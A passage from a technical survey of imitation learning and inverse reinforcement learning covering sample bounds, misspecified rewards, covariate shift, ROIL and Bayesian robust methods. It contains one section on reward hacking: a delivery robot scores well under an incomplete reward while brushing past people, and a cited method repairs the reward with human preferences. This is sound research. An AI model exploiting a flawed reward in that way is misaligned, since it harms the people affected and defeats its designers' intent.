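| MWAL, by Syed and Schapire | 18 ln(2k/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))² | 14,100 | 22,400 |
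| Abbeel and Ng | 2k ln(2k/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))² | 100,000 | 16 million |

Syed and Schapire's bound is nine times LPAL's because their features range from −1 to 1 and they reserve part of ε for stopping after finitely many rounds. Abbeel and Ng's bound has an extra factor of k because they require the Euclidean distance between μ̂_E and μ_E to be small. If each of 64 features is off by η, that distance is 8η. Each feature therefore has to be eight times as accurate, which by Hoeffding's inequality takes 64 times as many trajectories.

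Under Abbeel and Ng's assumption that ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1, the largest error in any single feature expectation bounds the loss. The errors cannot add up across features, because a reward that depends on more features must give them smaller weights on average. With 64 features, the average is at most 1/64 in absolute value. The number of features, k, therefore appears only in a logarithm, which comes from the union bound.

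The smaller count is too optimistic for the projection method in the worst case, although Syed and Schapire believed, after corresponding with Abbeel, that it holds there too. Let d be the difference between μ_E and the achievable point closest to μ̂_E in Euclidean distance. Projection guarantees only that ‖d‖₂² ≤ η‖d‖₁, which allows an error of (1 + √k)/2 times η on a single feature. For 64 features this is 4.5η, compared with 2η for LPAL.

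On Abbeel and Ng's grid, however, the factor of k disappears even for the Euclidean distance. Exactly one feature is 1 at any time, so a trajectory's 64 totals add up to 1/(1 − γ) and their Euclidean length is at most that. The mean squared error of the estimate is therefore at most 1/(m(1 − γ)²), and with 400 trajectories the root mean squared error is at most ε/2.

### Trajectories that stop early

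A recorded trajectory ends after some number of steps, H, and the missing remainder could have added up to γᴴ/(1 − γ) to each total. Syed and Schapire keep this below a chosen ε_H by requiring

H ≥ ln(1/(ε_H(1 − γ))) / (1 − γ).

With ε_H(1 − γ) = 0.01, 47 steps are enough for γ = 0.9 and 461 for γ = 0.99. Truncation adds up to 2ε_H to the regret, which leaves less room for sampling error. In the example with 64 features, it takes 0.02 of the allowed 0.1, so the number of trajectories needed rises from 1,570 to about 2,450.

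More trajectories of the same length do not reduce the truncation error. But when features cannot be negative, truncation can only make the estimate too low, so adding γᴴ/(2(1 − γ)) to every entry halves the largest possible error.

### Estimated transition probabilities

These counts assume that the learner knows the transition probabilities. Syed and Schapire sketch a method for estimating them from the expert's trajectories. The learner uses its estimates only for state-action pairs that the expert visited often, and assumes that every other pair leads to an imaginary dead state. The required number of trajectories then grows as |S|³|A|/ε³. For 100 states, four actions and ε = 1, it is about nine million, leaving out an unspecified constant, and the number of features hardly affects it.

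Recovering a reward from estimated transitions can be harder still. Komanduru and Honorio seek a reward under which the expert is optimal in the true environment. Their sample bound grows as 1/β², where β is the largest margin by which a reward of fixed size can make the expert's action beat every alternative. If β is zero, no finite number of samples is enough, because even the slightest error in the estimated transitions can make the expert's action look worse than another.

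### Faster rates, and what they measure

With n demonstrations, Hoeffding's inequality gives an error of order 1/√n. The faster 1/n rate in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applies to the divergence between the expert's and the learner's trajectories, not to the loss in return.

The improvement comes from the bonus for random actions, which makes the expert's shortfall a smooth, bowl-shaped function of w. An error e in μ̂_E tilts this function and moves its minimum by a distance roughly proportional to e. Near the minimum, a move of that size raises the function's value only in proportion to e², which falls as 1/n.

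The proof requires bounded features, weights in an L2-ball and a minimum number of demonstrations. The function being minimised must also curve in every direction, which means that any change in the weights must change the agent's behaviour. Abbeel and Ng's highway problem violates this condition because adding the same number to all five position weights does not change the agent's behaviour. The proof still works if the analyst treats weight vectors that differ only in this way as the same. The paper also proves that no method can estimate the weights at a faster rate when transitions are deterministic and some reward in the set explains the expert's behaviour.

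For returns, the same paper bounds the loss by twice the sampling error, which still falls as 1/√n, plus a term for the bonus. With ten steps and four actions, this term is at most 10 ln 4 ≈ 13.9 times the strength of the bonus, so a strength of 0.01 adds at most 0.14. The bound improves on Hoeffding's inequality in one respect, because it uses the actual variance of the expert's feature totals, while Hoeffding's inequality allows for a standard deviation of half the range. If the true standard deviation is a tenth of the range, the main term of the new bound requires 1/25 as many demonstrations.

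In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) obtain a fast rate without assuming known transitions or linear rewards. Their method penalises the learner for departing from a reference policy and penalises the adversary, with strength α, on the square of the reward. After N demonstrations and K episodes of practice, the error in the penalised objective falls as 1/N + 1/K, even if the expert acts at random. The proof assumes that the learner's function class can represent every value estimate the algorithm has to fit.

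Zhou and colleagues caution that the rate does not apply to the ordinary return. For rewards between −1 and 1 and episodes of H steps, the reward penalty can shift the objective by αH/2, so a true loss of ε requires α to be of order ε/H. The factor H/(αε) in the bound on N then becomes H²/ε², which is the slow rate.

### Replaying the expert's actions

A fast rate for the return itself is possible if the expert always takes the same action in a given state. Matching features can do worse than copying the expert's actions. Suppose an expert presses a button that leads to a good room or a bad room with equal probability, then stays in that room for ten steps. A second button, which the expert never presses, always leads to the bad room. By chance, 55 of 100 demonstrations end in the bad room. A learner with one feature per room can match these frequencies only by pressing the second button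 a tenth of the time. On average, it then spends half a step more in the bad room than the expert does, whereas copying the expert's button would have matched the expert exactly.

Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation*, prove that matching can lose on the order of H/√N in a problem with only two states and two actions. Copying actions loses on the order of |S|H²/N in the worst case, because after one mistake the learner can spend the rest of the episode in states where it has no demonstrations to copy.

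Their remedy is to improve the estimate before matching it. The learner uses half of the demonstrations to identify states where it knows the expert's action. It replays those actions many times in a simulator, which averages out the randomness of the transitions. Once a trajectory reaches a state where the expert's action is unknown, the learner uses the recorded totals from the other half of the demonstrations for the remaining steps. The loss is then at most on the order of H^(3/2)/N or H/√N, whichever is smaller. With 100 steps and 1,000 demonstrations, the worst-case losses are 10 for copying, 3.2 for matching and 1 for replay, ignoring constants and the number of states. Swamy and colleagues also report much better policies on several simulated control tasks, where they replaced the list of known states with a learned measure of confidence.

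Replay works well with LPAL. LPAL already requires the transition probabilities, so the learner can calculate the replayed part exactly, and only the numbers μ̂_E in the linear program change. However, the demonstrations must include the expert's actions, because these cannot be determined from the feature totals alone.

### A reward that the features cannot express

Now suppose that the true reward is r = Φw + e, where w lies in W and the remainder e(s, a) is never larger than ε_R in absolute value. The smallest ε_R for which some w achieves this is the representation error. The learner's regret becomes

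(u_E − u)ᵀr = (μ_E − μ)ᵀw + (u_E − u)ᵀe.

LPAL controls only (μ_E − μ)ᵀw. The rest of the loss comes from errors in the reward and can reach 2ε_R/(1 − γ), because the entries of u_E and of u each sum to 1/(1 − γ). Syed and Schapire's theorem includes the same term. Abbeel and Ng say only that performance degrades gracefully, in proportion to the largest error, without stating the factor 1/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 and ε_R = 0.01, the extra loss is at most 2, or 2% of the return from a reward of 1 at every step. Small errors in the reward are therefore tolerable, but a missing feature usually causes a large error.

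At each step, a delivery robot in a hospital corridor can wait, drive past people at a distance, or brush past them. The discount factor is γ = 0.9. The analyst has listed only one feature, progress, but the expert gives progress a weight of ½ and brushing past people a weight of −½.

| Action | Progress | Brushes past people | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drive at a distance | 1 | 0 | ½ |
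| Brush past | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The expert always drives at a distance, so its feature expectation for progress is 10 and its true return is 5. A robot that brushes past everyone also has a feature expectation of 10, so LPAL computes a worst-case regret of zero for it. But its true return is 0, no better than waiting in the corridor. The best approximation to the true reward gives progress a weight of ¼ and is off by ¼ for both ways of driving. The bound is therefore 2 × ¼ × 10 = 5, which equals the difference between the expert's true return and the robot's.

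Unlimited demonstrations would not change this result. But the fault is easy to find in the occupancy frequencies, because at every step the robot does something the expert never does. An analyst can check for such differences before trusting a low reported regret.

A list of features can also include every relevant quantity but lack a needed combination of them. Suppose the list contains speed and the presence of people. The expert drives at full speed in empty stretches and at half speed near people, and it meets people half of the time, so its average speed is 75% of full speed. A robot that drives at half speed in empty stretches and at full speed near people has the same average speed and meets people just as often. Distinguishing the two requires a feature for speed near people, which the list lacks.

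With the L1-ball, adding doubtful features requires few extra trajectories. Going from 64 to 128 features raises the required number from 1,570 to about 1,710. The learner then has to imitate the expert in more respects, including irrelevant ones, but this is still much safer than leaving out a feature that matters.

### Learners that cannot do what the expert does

The 2η bound assumed that the learner could carry out the expert's policy. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, point out that this assumption often fails. A self-driving car may not recognise the hand gestures that a human driver responds to, and a humanoid robot's joints differ from a person's. The paper calls the resulting loss misspecification error, which no amount of data or computation removes.

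If the closest available policy is a distance b from μ_E, the triangle inequality bounds LPAL's worst-case regret by b + 2η. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove a comparable result for STILE, an algorithm that picks from a finite list of policies to limit the worst-case loss over all bounded rewards. Its loss is at most 3/(1 − γ) times the L1 distance between the expert's distribution over state-action pairs and that of the closest policy on the list, plus a sampling term of order 1/√N.

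A good list of features can make b much smaller than that distance. A robot that opens doors with its elbow never takes the same action as a person who uses a hand, but if the features record only whether the door opened, how long it took and whether anything broke, the robot may match the person on all three. STILE's guarantee would be useless here, because the robot's and the person's distributions barely overlap.

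Some limits on the robot can be included in the linear program. If the robot cannot take an action in some state, the analyst sets the corresponding entry of u to zero. A limit on what the robot can see is harder to include. If two states look the same to the robot, it must choose actions with the same probabilities in both, and this condition is not linear in u.

Starting simulator episodes in the expert's states, the usual shortcut, can waste effort on states the learner cannot reach. A humanoid robot may learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point without ever being able to reach that point. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues show that it helps to add starting states that good policies within the learner's abilities would visit, such as states from recordings of the robot itself.

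### Repairing a reward after the fact

Sometimes people notice a missing feature only when they watch the learner. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the analyst's reward and add a learned correction. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, trains a policy on the current reward and collects people's preferences between pairs of trajectories from this policy and from a reference policy. It then fits a correction to these preferences and repeats the process.

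People's preferences alone do not determine whether the preferred trajectory should get more reward or the rejected one less. The method tends to lower the reward of the rejected trajectory, on the grounds that designers more often reward bad behaviour by accident than overlook good behaviour. It also avoids changing the reward of trajectories that the original reward already ranked correctly. In the hospital, the expert's demonstrations could serve as the reference. The progress reward ranks keeping a distance and brushing past equally, but people prefer the robot that keeps its distance, so the correction lowers the reward for brushing past.

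On a set of benchmarks where faulty rewards lead to bad behaviour, the method matched or beat learning a reward from preferences alone, and needed substantially fewer comparisons. The correction is a neural network that takes whole transitions as input, so it can express a combination such as speed near people if the recorded state includes people's positions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove their theoretical guarantee only for a variant of the method in finite problems where the true return is linear in known features of the trajectory, so the guarantee does not cover a feature that nobody has thought of.

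## Demonstrations that do not show how often the expert visits each state

More demonstrations improve the estimate μ̂_E only if they record each state about as often as the expert visits it. A driving instructor may spend half a lesson on merging into fast traffic, although merging is perhaps 1% of the instructor's own driving. A learner that matches the recorded frequencies would try to spend half its time merging.

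Demonstrations have covariate shift when their states are distributed differently from the states the expert would visit. Doko and colleagues, whose ROIL method is meant for such data, name several causes. Teachers pick out the hardest situations. The expert may have started from different states than the learner will. The records may not form trajectories, as when a doctor notes the right treatment for each of several unrelated patients. Small samples and errors in the model further distort how often each state appears.

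In imitation learning the term more often refers, as in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), to the learner's own drift into unfamiliar states after a mistake. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) calculate the reward lost by a learner that errs with probability ε at each step and never recovers. Over 100 steps with ε = 0.001, it makes a mistake in fewer than one episode in ten but loses about five steps' worth of reward per episode on average. In that case the learner departs from correctly recorded state frequencies, whereas when a teacher chooses the states, the recorded frequencies are themselves wrong, so even a learner that matches them perfectly goes wrong.

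### Staying or leaving

An agent starts in state s1, with discount factor γ = 0.9. At each step it can stay there or move to s2, where it has only one action and can never leave. The expert always stays in s1. A teacher writes down what the expert would do in each state, one record per state, instead of watching the expert. Weighting the two records equally and scaling their total to 1/(1 − γ) = 10 gives an estimate of 5 discounted visits for staying in s1 and 5 for s2.

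No policy has these frequencies, because an agent can reach s2 only by leaving s1. If a policy stays x times, the flow constraints imply that it leaves 1 − 0.1x times and makes 9 − 0.9x visits to s2. With one feature per state-action pair and weights in the L1-ball, LPAL minimises the largest of |5 − x|, 1 − 0.1x and |0.9x − 4|, which gives x = 5.

| | Stay | Leave | In s2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 10 | 0 | 0 |
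| Estimate from one record per state | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| LPAL | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| GAIL, without a bonus for randomness | 5.1 | 0.5 | 4.4 |

LPAL's policy leaves s1 with probability 1/11 at each step, although the records show that the expert stays. If only staying earns a reward, the learner gets half the expert's return. The optimal value of the linear program is only 0.5, because it measures regret against the estimate rather than the expert. A thousand records per state would give the same estimate and therefore the same result.

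GAIL, which matches occupancy frequencies through a classifier, does little better. Doko and colleagues use a similar two-state problem, in which staying has a small chance ε of failing, to prove that both methods can fail even when the demonstrations cover every state. Their published formula for the expert's frequencies gives a negative value when ε is below 1 − γ, but the simpler numbers above support their conclusion.

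A learner that just copied the two recorded actions would have matched the expert exactly. A learner that replayed them in a simulator before matching frequencies, as Swamy and colleagues propose, would also have matched the expert exactly, because the replayed agent would never leave s1.

### Every expert who fits the records

ROIL (Robust Offline Imitation Learning) uses the recorded actions but not how often each state appears. It assumes that the expert always takes the same action in a given state. A policy is consistent with the records if it takes the recorded action in every recorded state, and it may do anything elsewhere. The occupancy frequencies of the consistent policies form the set U_D, which contains every u that satisfies the flow constraints and has u(s, a) = 0 wherever the records show an action other than a in s. These extra conditions are linear, so U_D is a convex polytope,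 like the set of all occupancy frequencies.

The expert could be any member of this set, so ROIL guards against all of them at once:

min over u ∈ U_D of max over u′ ∈ U_D of max over w ∈ W of (u′ − u)ᵀΦw.

Here u belongs to the learner and u′ to a possible expert. LPAL uses a single estimate in place of u′. The flow constraints use the start distribution the learner will face, so it does not matter where the demonstrations began.

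The two maxima can be computed even though the objective multiplies two unknowns, u′ and w, because the worst weights always lie at one of the L1-ball's 2k corners. Each corner rewards a single feature or its negative, so the worst expert there is the consistent policy that collects the most or the least of that feature. Finding that policy is an ordinary planning problem with some actions fixed in advance.

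Let Mᵢ and mᵢ be the largest and smallest feature expectations that consistent policies can reach on feature i. Once the 2k planning problems have supplied these numbers, one linear program finds the learner's policy:

minimise t

subject to Mᵢ − t ≤ (Φᵀu)ᵢ ≤ mᵢ + t for each feature i, and u ∈ U_D.

The optimal t is at least half the widest range Mᵢ − mᵢ, so an analyst can compare these ranges to find the feature whose range further demonstrations need to narrow.

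In the staying example, only one policy is consistent with the records. Its frequencies are (10, 0, 0), all the ranges are zero, and ROIL returns the expert's policy. Doko and colleagues prove more generally that if the expert is deterministic and the records cover every state, the expert's occupancy frequency is the only solution. This is a weak guarantee, since a lookup table also meets it, and they concede that full coverage is uncommon in practice. The result matters mainly because LPAL and GAIL can fail to recover the expert's policy under the same conditions.

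The consistent set requires the learner to take each recorded action with certainty, so one mistaken record in a state forces the learner to repeat the mistake on every visit. If the expert sometimes goes left and sometimes right from the same state, no policy can meet this requirement. For such experts, Doko and colleagues suggest requiring only that the learner's action probabilities lie within a tolerance of the recorded proportions. Multiplying that condition by the number of visits to the state makes it linear in u, so the problem remains a linear program.

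### The centre of the consistent set

By the dual-norm formula, the worst case over the L1-ball is the largest mismatch in any one feature. ROIL therefore looks for a point whose greatest distance to any consistent policy's feature expectations is as small as possible, called the Chebyshev centre of the set of those expectations. With two features, this set is a polygon, and the learner aims for the centre of the smallest square that encloses it and has sides parallel to the axes.

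The picture also shows why Doko and colleagues regard the L1-ball as crucial. With the L2-ball, distance would be Euclidean, and the learner would have to find the smallest circle enclosing the polygon. The point furthest from the learner would still be a corner of the consistent set, but the learner could no longer find it one feature at a time. The corners correspond to deterministic policies, so with 20 unrecorded states and four actions there can be 4²⁰ corners, about a trillion.

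With three or more features, the centre of the box can lie outside the consistent set. Suppose the records show which action the expert takes at the start, and this action leads to an unrecorded choice between three outcomes, with feature expectations (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The action the expert declined leads to (½, ½, ½). The best consistent policy mixes the three outcomes equally and can lose ⅔, while the declined action can lose only ½. Doko and colleagues let the learner use any policy in the geometric version and treat it as equivalent to the linear program, but here the two give different answers. The linear program keeps to the expert's recorded action, so its worst-case loss is larger.

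### Where the records are silent

The recovery result requires full coverage. Doko and colleagues show this with an example in which the agent starts in state s1, where one action leads to s2 and the other to s3. The agent then stays there, earning 1 per step in s2 or −1 per step in s3. The only feature equals this reward. With γ = 0.9, going to s2 returns 9 and going to s3 returns −9. The expert goes to s2, and every record comes from s2.

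The records do not show which action the expert takes in s1, so the consistent policies' feature expectations range from −9 to 9. ROIL chooses the midpoint of this range by taking each action with probability ½. Its return is 0, which is 9 less than the expert's. LPAL estimates the feature expectation as 10, because all the recorded visits are to s2. The closest any policy can get is 9, by always going to s2, so LPAL chooses the same policy as the expert.

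An expert who went to s3 would presumably have left records there. ROIL cannot use their absence as evidence, because it allows for a teacher who picks states freely. The result also depends on the feature's sign being unknown. If the analyst knew that more of the feature was better, ROIL would only have to protect against experts who collect more of it than the learner does, and it would also go to s2.

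Matching the state frequencies in the demonstrations is appropriate if they are a recording of the expert acting, but not if a teacher picked the states. The list of state-action pairs does not generally show which of these happened, so the analyst has to find out how the data were collected.

### Trusting the frequencies in part

When the recorded frequencies are roughly right, Doko and colleagues restrict the consistent set to policies whose feature expectations lie within ε of the estimate μ̂_E on every feature. The method resembles LPAL when ε is small and reduces to basic ROIL when ε is large.

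In the last example, the estimate is 10 and the largest achievable value is 9. With ε = 3, the remaining experts have returns between 7 and 9, so ROIL aims for 8 and loses 1 instead of 9.

If η is the largest error in μ̂_E and the learner's policy also satisfies the new condition, the regret is at most η + ε for every reward in the set. As with LPAL, this follows from the triangle inequality, and setting ε = η gives the same bound of 2η. The argument holds for every policy in the restricted set, even the worst, so the bound does not reflect any benefit ROIL gets from aiming at the middle.

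The analyst doesn't know η, so they must choose ε some other way. Doko and colleagues suggest taking the smallest mismatch with μ̂_E that any policy can achieve and multiplying it by a constant of at least 1. In the staying example, the smallest mismatch is 0.5, while the true error is 5. With any constant below 10, no policy is both consistent with the recorded actions and close enough to the estimate, so the linear program has no solution. This is a useful warning that the teacher's states are not the expert's. But a wrong estimate can also happen to match some policy exactly. The rule then sets ε to zero, whatever the constant, and treats the estimate as exact.

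MIMIC-MD, an earlier algorithm by Rajaraman and colleagues, already combined the two kinds of evidence. It copies the expert in every state that the demonstrations visit and matches frequencies only in the remaining states. It requires known transitions, a deterministic expert and complete trajectories of the expert's own behaviour. Like replay, it limits the loss to the order of H^(3/2)/N for N trajectories of H steps, if the number of states is fixed. Its guarantee does not cover a teacher who picks the states, but it improves with more data, whereas ROIL's does not improve until coverage is complete.

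### Sampling rewards in ROIL-P

Basic ROIL allows the expert to pursue any reward in the L1-ball, including rewards under which the recorded actions are poor choices. Ruling these rewards out can reduce the loss substantially. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han et al., 2021) studies problems with three states and a reward only at the end. If the expert is optimal, the paper's algorithm has a loss that falls as 1/N. Without that assumption, no algorithm can achieve a loss of √H/N with high probability, where H is the number of steps. For 100 steps, √H/N is ten times 1/N.

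ROIL-P prunes the reward set to weights under which the expert is within ρ of optimal. It draws weight vectors uniformly from the L1-ball and sets ρ to keep 10% of them. For each remaining vector, it solves a planning problem for the best consistent expert and adds one inequality to the linear program. Sampling avoids listing the corners of the pruned set, of which there may be very many, but the guarantee covers only the sampled rewards and their mixtures.

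The pruning test needs the expert's return, which ROIL-P computes from the recorded frequencies. This appears to bring back the weakness that ROIL was supposed to remove. Doko and colleagues reply that whether a policy is optimal does not depend on where it starts. This is true of policies, but the test is applied to an estimate that may not correspond to any policy.

In the staying example, if reward is given only for staying, the estimate (5, 0, 5) has a return of 5 and the best policy has 10, a shortfall of 5. If reward is given only for being in s2, the estimate again has a return of 5 but the best policy has 9, a shortfall of 4. With ρ = 4.5, the test discards the first reward, which explains the expert perfectly, and keeps the second, under which the expert does as badly as possible. This does no harm here, because the records cover both states and leave the learner nothing to decide.

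Demonstrations that leave out a state can be harmful. Suppose an agent starts in a hall, chooses one of two rooms, and stays there. Each room has its own feature, and only room 1 has a reward, so the expert would go there. A teacher who thinks room 2 is more instructive supplies three records from room 2, one from room 1 and none from the hall. The estimated feature expectations are then (2.5, 7.5) for the features of rooms 1 and 2.

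Basic ROIL enters each room with probability ½ and loses 4.5 of the expert's return of 9. If ROIL-P keeps 10% of the L1-ball, the remaining weights favour room 2 by up to 0.39 and room 1 by at most 0.11. To balance the two risks, the learner enters room 1 with probability 2/9 and loses 7. LPAL returns the same policy. The objection is therefore sound. In unrecorded states, ROIL-P can depend on the recorded frequencies as much as LPAL does.

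Without frequencies, the analyst can still test a reward by keeping it if at least one consistent policy comes within ρ of the best return under it. ROIL-P already computes the return of the best consistent policy for each reward it keeps. In the staying example, this test would keep the reward for staying, which has a shortfall of 0, and discard the reward for s2, which has a shortfall of 9. In the two-room example, it would discard nothing, and the learner would go back to an even split.

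### The 40 by 40 grid

Doko and colleagues tested the methods on a grid of 1,600 cells, where each cell's colour determines its features and a move sometimes leads to a different cell than intended. They drew the true reward at random from the L1-ball, gave the methods up to 10,000 records of an optimal expert's actions, and averaged the results over ten random seeds. The on-policy records came from the expert's own trajectories. For the off-policy records, an agent moving at random visited the states, and the expert supplied the action for each.

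LPAL did very well on-policy, where more records improve its estimate. Off-policy, it and the other frequency-matching methods failed, because more records only improve their estimate of where a random walker goes. ROIL worked well in both settings, although it was conservative when there were few records. ROIL-P improved on it significantly. The comparison also included GAIL and a naive learner that copied recorded actions and acted at random in states without one.

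Frequency matching fails convincingly, since the failure follows from the construction and would persist with any amount of data. ROIL's off-policy success is easier to achieve when data are plentiful. If 10,000 records were spread uniformly at random over the grid, they would miss only about three cells, and any method that copies recorded actions would do well. With 2,000 records, the learner would have to infer actions for about 460 cells with no records, so the left-hand part of the curves is a better test of ROIL.

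Doko and colleagues attribute ROIL-P's advantage to pruning, but pruning cannot fully explain it off-policy. On this grid, a cell's features do not depend on the action, so μ̂_E depends only on which cells appear in the records, and a random walker picked those cells. The test therefore keeps rewards under which random walking is nearly optimal, regardless of what the expert wants.

Sampling probably accounts for much of the gain. In an L1-ball with 64 features, the largest weight in a random vector is typically about 0.07, so the sampled rewards mix many features and never come near the corners, which basic ROIL guards against. The true reward in the experiment came from the same uniform distribution as ROIL-P's samples. This gives ROIL-P an advantage it might not have in practice, where the source of the reward is unknown. Running ROIL-P with samples but no pruning would separate the effect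 of sampling from that of pruning.

### When the environment changes as well

ROIL assumes that the learner knows the transition probabilities. If these change after the demonstrations, the analyst can put the new probabilities into the flow constraints, and the method still works as long as the expert would take the same actions. It fails in the two rooms with rewired buttons, where an expert who wants to be on the right would now press the other button.

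For this reason, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, let the reward depend only on states. Their learner observes how often the expert visits each state in the expert's environment and tries to match those frequencies in its own. A match may not exist, because the expert's frequencies need not satisfy the learner's flow constraints. When one does, the loss caused by the mismatch is at most

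γR_max d/(1 − γ)²,

where R_max bounds the size of the reward and d is the largest difference between the two environments' next-state distributions, summed over states. With R_max = 1 and d = 0.02, the bound is 1.8 for γ = 0.9, which is tolerable. For γ = 0.99 it is 198, when no two policies can differ by more than 200. Viano and colleagues prove that the bound is tight, so long tasks can be very sensitive to small errors in a simulator. Their remedy is to train the learner against an opponent that sometimes disturbs its moves. In their experiments, this gave steadier performance than the standard method, but it requires an environment or simulator to train in.

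Other methods use only the original demonstrations. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (Seo, Lee and colleagues) addresses a mismatch in state distributions while the dynamics stay the same. *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* (Agrawal, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents BE-DROIL, which also allows the dynamics to change. An adversary reweights the recorded transitions as though the expert had acted in a different environment, and the learner minimises its worst weighted error in copying the expert's actions. The new weights must satisfy flow constraints, which rule out visits that no environment would produce.

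This protection covers only recorded states, because an adversary can increase the weight of a rare recorded state but not of a state with no records. The theory also limits how much the adversary should be allowed to change the weights. If every next-state distribution moves by at most ρ′ in total variation, the occupancy distribution moves by at most ρ′/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 and ρ′ = 0.01, this limit is 1, which allows any change, so in practice the user has to tune the size of the set.

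Agrawal and colleagues tested BE-DROIL on four simulated walking and running robots after altering gravity, joint stiffness, damping or motor strength. On three of them, it withstood these changes better than plain copying and an earlier robust method. On the fourth, a two-legged runner, it did best when the joints grew stiffer, but its performance dropped faster under extra damping and friction. Agrawal and colleagues tuned BE-DROIL's settings on one robot and reused them on the others, while the earlier method had separate settings for each.

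Robust training of this kind takes hours for each task. Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026), in *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, start instead from a behaviour foundation model, a network that is trained in advance on exploratory data and turns a short vector of numbers into a policy. Their method searches for the vector whose policy best copies the expert under the worst change in dynamics. Not counting the advance training, it took 5 or 10 minutes per task, depending on the version, compared with 6 hours 10 minutes for BE-DROIL. It also earned higher returns on a simulated walker with added body mass. The comparison favours this method because a foundation model of the same kind generated the expert demonstrations, so its own model can probably produce a policy very close to the expert's.

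The size of the set of possible changes involves a trade-off here too. On a jumping task with a four-legged robot, a small set gave slightly higher returns than a larger one in the original environment, but its returns dropped sharply when the ground changed, while the larger set's returns declined more gradually.

A learner that can observe the new environment can also adapt to it. In *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, Yoon and Seo (2026) train a policy offline on expert and supplementary demonstrations, then detect shifts during deployment and adapt the policy using the robot's own experience. This suits tasks where some clumsy attempts are acceptable.

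*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) instead lets the learner stop. Like ROIL, it uses policies consistent with the recorded actions. The learner follows one such policy and stops at the first state where any of a small group of others would act differently. In ROIL's three-state counterexample, the learner would stop in s1 if the group included a policy for each action, whereas ROIL picks an action there at random.

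To choose the group, the algorithm needs trajectories of the same expert in the new environment. These only have to record the states, as dashcam footage does without the steering commands. The group should rarely let the learner continue past a point where it departs from the expert. Sets of at most 20 policies are enough for an average failure rate of 5%, however long the task, and the algorithm combines a few such sets. The guarantee limits both how often the learner stops in the original environment and how much it loses in the new one before stopping. If the loss is measured as a fraction of the largest possible cost of a trajectory, bringing both below 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 2.1 million trajectories from each environment when there are a million candidate policies.

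Goel and colleagues assign no penalty after the learner stops, and their guarantee does not limit how often it stops in the new environment when the dynamics differ greatly. A car can usually pull over, but a surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation needs someone to take over.

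## Between the worst case and the average: weighing rewards by plausibility

ROIL-P discards some of the rewards under which the expert does badly and guards equally against the rest, while LPAL discards none. Suppose a driver clips one traffic cone during a long demonstration and steers around thousands. Over the L1-ball, a learner that never clips a cone falls short of the driver on that feature, because the adversary may pick a reward for clipping cones, even though the demonstration makes that reward very implausible.

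Brown and colleagues object that guarding against such rewards makes a learner too cautious, like a robot that avoids every unfamiliar patch of red floor because it might be lava. They also argue that the right amount of caution depends on the stakes. A car should treat an unknown object on the road as a hazard, but a new floor pattern poses little risk to a robot vacuum cleaner.

The lava example fits a learner that maximises its worst-case return better than it fits LPAL, which would cross the red floor if the expert did. LPAL's caution consists of imitating the expert, including habits that are probably irrelevant or mistaken, such as clipping the cone.

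### Replies that need no prior

Worst-case planning does not require probabilities for the rewards, which an analyst may have no basis for assigning. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) emphasises that it also guarantees a policy no worse than the expert under any reward in the set. A policy chosen for its average return can do very badly under the true reward.

The set can also incorporate evidence without a prior. In an example by Lazzati and Metelli, a learner uses one demonstration and five comparisons to estimate how strongly a person, Alice, prefers one policy to another. The true value is 0.39, and the rewards that fit this feedback allow any value from −0.62 to 1.02. The midpoint, 0.2, is at most 0.82 from any value in that range, while a method that picks an arbitrary reward from the set could be off by 1.64.

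But the range includes zero, so the feedback does not show which policy Alice prefers. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that the smallest worst-case loss can be too large. They advise collecting more feedback or, if none is available, accepting a weaker guarantee. A probability distribution over rewards can provide such a guarantee.

### Sampling rewards from a posterior

Brown and colleagues call their method BROIL, for Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning. It requires a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each reward in light of the demonstrations. By Bayes' theorem, this is proportional to the reward's prior probability times the probability that an expert with that reward would have taken the recorded actions. Brown and colleagues assume that the expert takes action a in state s with probability

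exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b)),

where Q(s, a) is the best return available after taking a in s, and β measures how reliably the expert picks the better action.

The choice of β strongly affects how much a single recorded action favours one reward over another. Suppose one reward makes turning left better by 1 and another makes turning right better by 1. A single recorded left turn favours the first reward by e^β to 1, which is about 7 to 1 for β = 2 and 22,000 to 1 for β = 10, the value Brown and colleagues used. If the turn was a mistake, a high β leaves the learner confident in the wrong reward.

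The formula gives the probability of an action in a given state, however the expert reached that state. A teacher can therefore choose the states without distorting the posterior, as long as the choice does not depend on the reward.

The posterior usually has no formula, so Brown and colleagues sample from it. They repeatedly make a small random change to the weights, plan for the new reward to find its Q values, and accept or reject the change according to how well the new reward explains the demonstrations. They discard the first 500 samples and keep only some of the rest, because successive samples resemble each other. If they kept every fifth, a set of 2,000 rewards would require solving about 10,500 planning problems.

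### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Suppose the posterior consists of five equally likely rewards. The expert takes a long route, and the learner is considering a shortcut.

| | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | Reward 4 | Reward 5 | Mean | Mean of worst 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut's return | −20 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 2 | −10 |
| Expert's return | −22 | −2 | 10 | 6 | 3 | −1 | −12 |
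| Shortcut minus expert | 2 | 2 | −5 | 4 | 12 | 3 | −1.5 |

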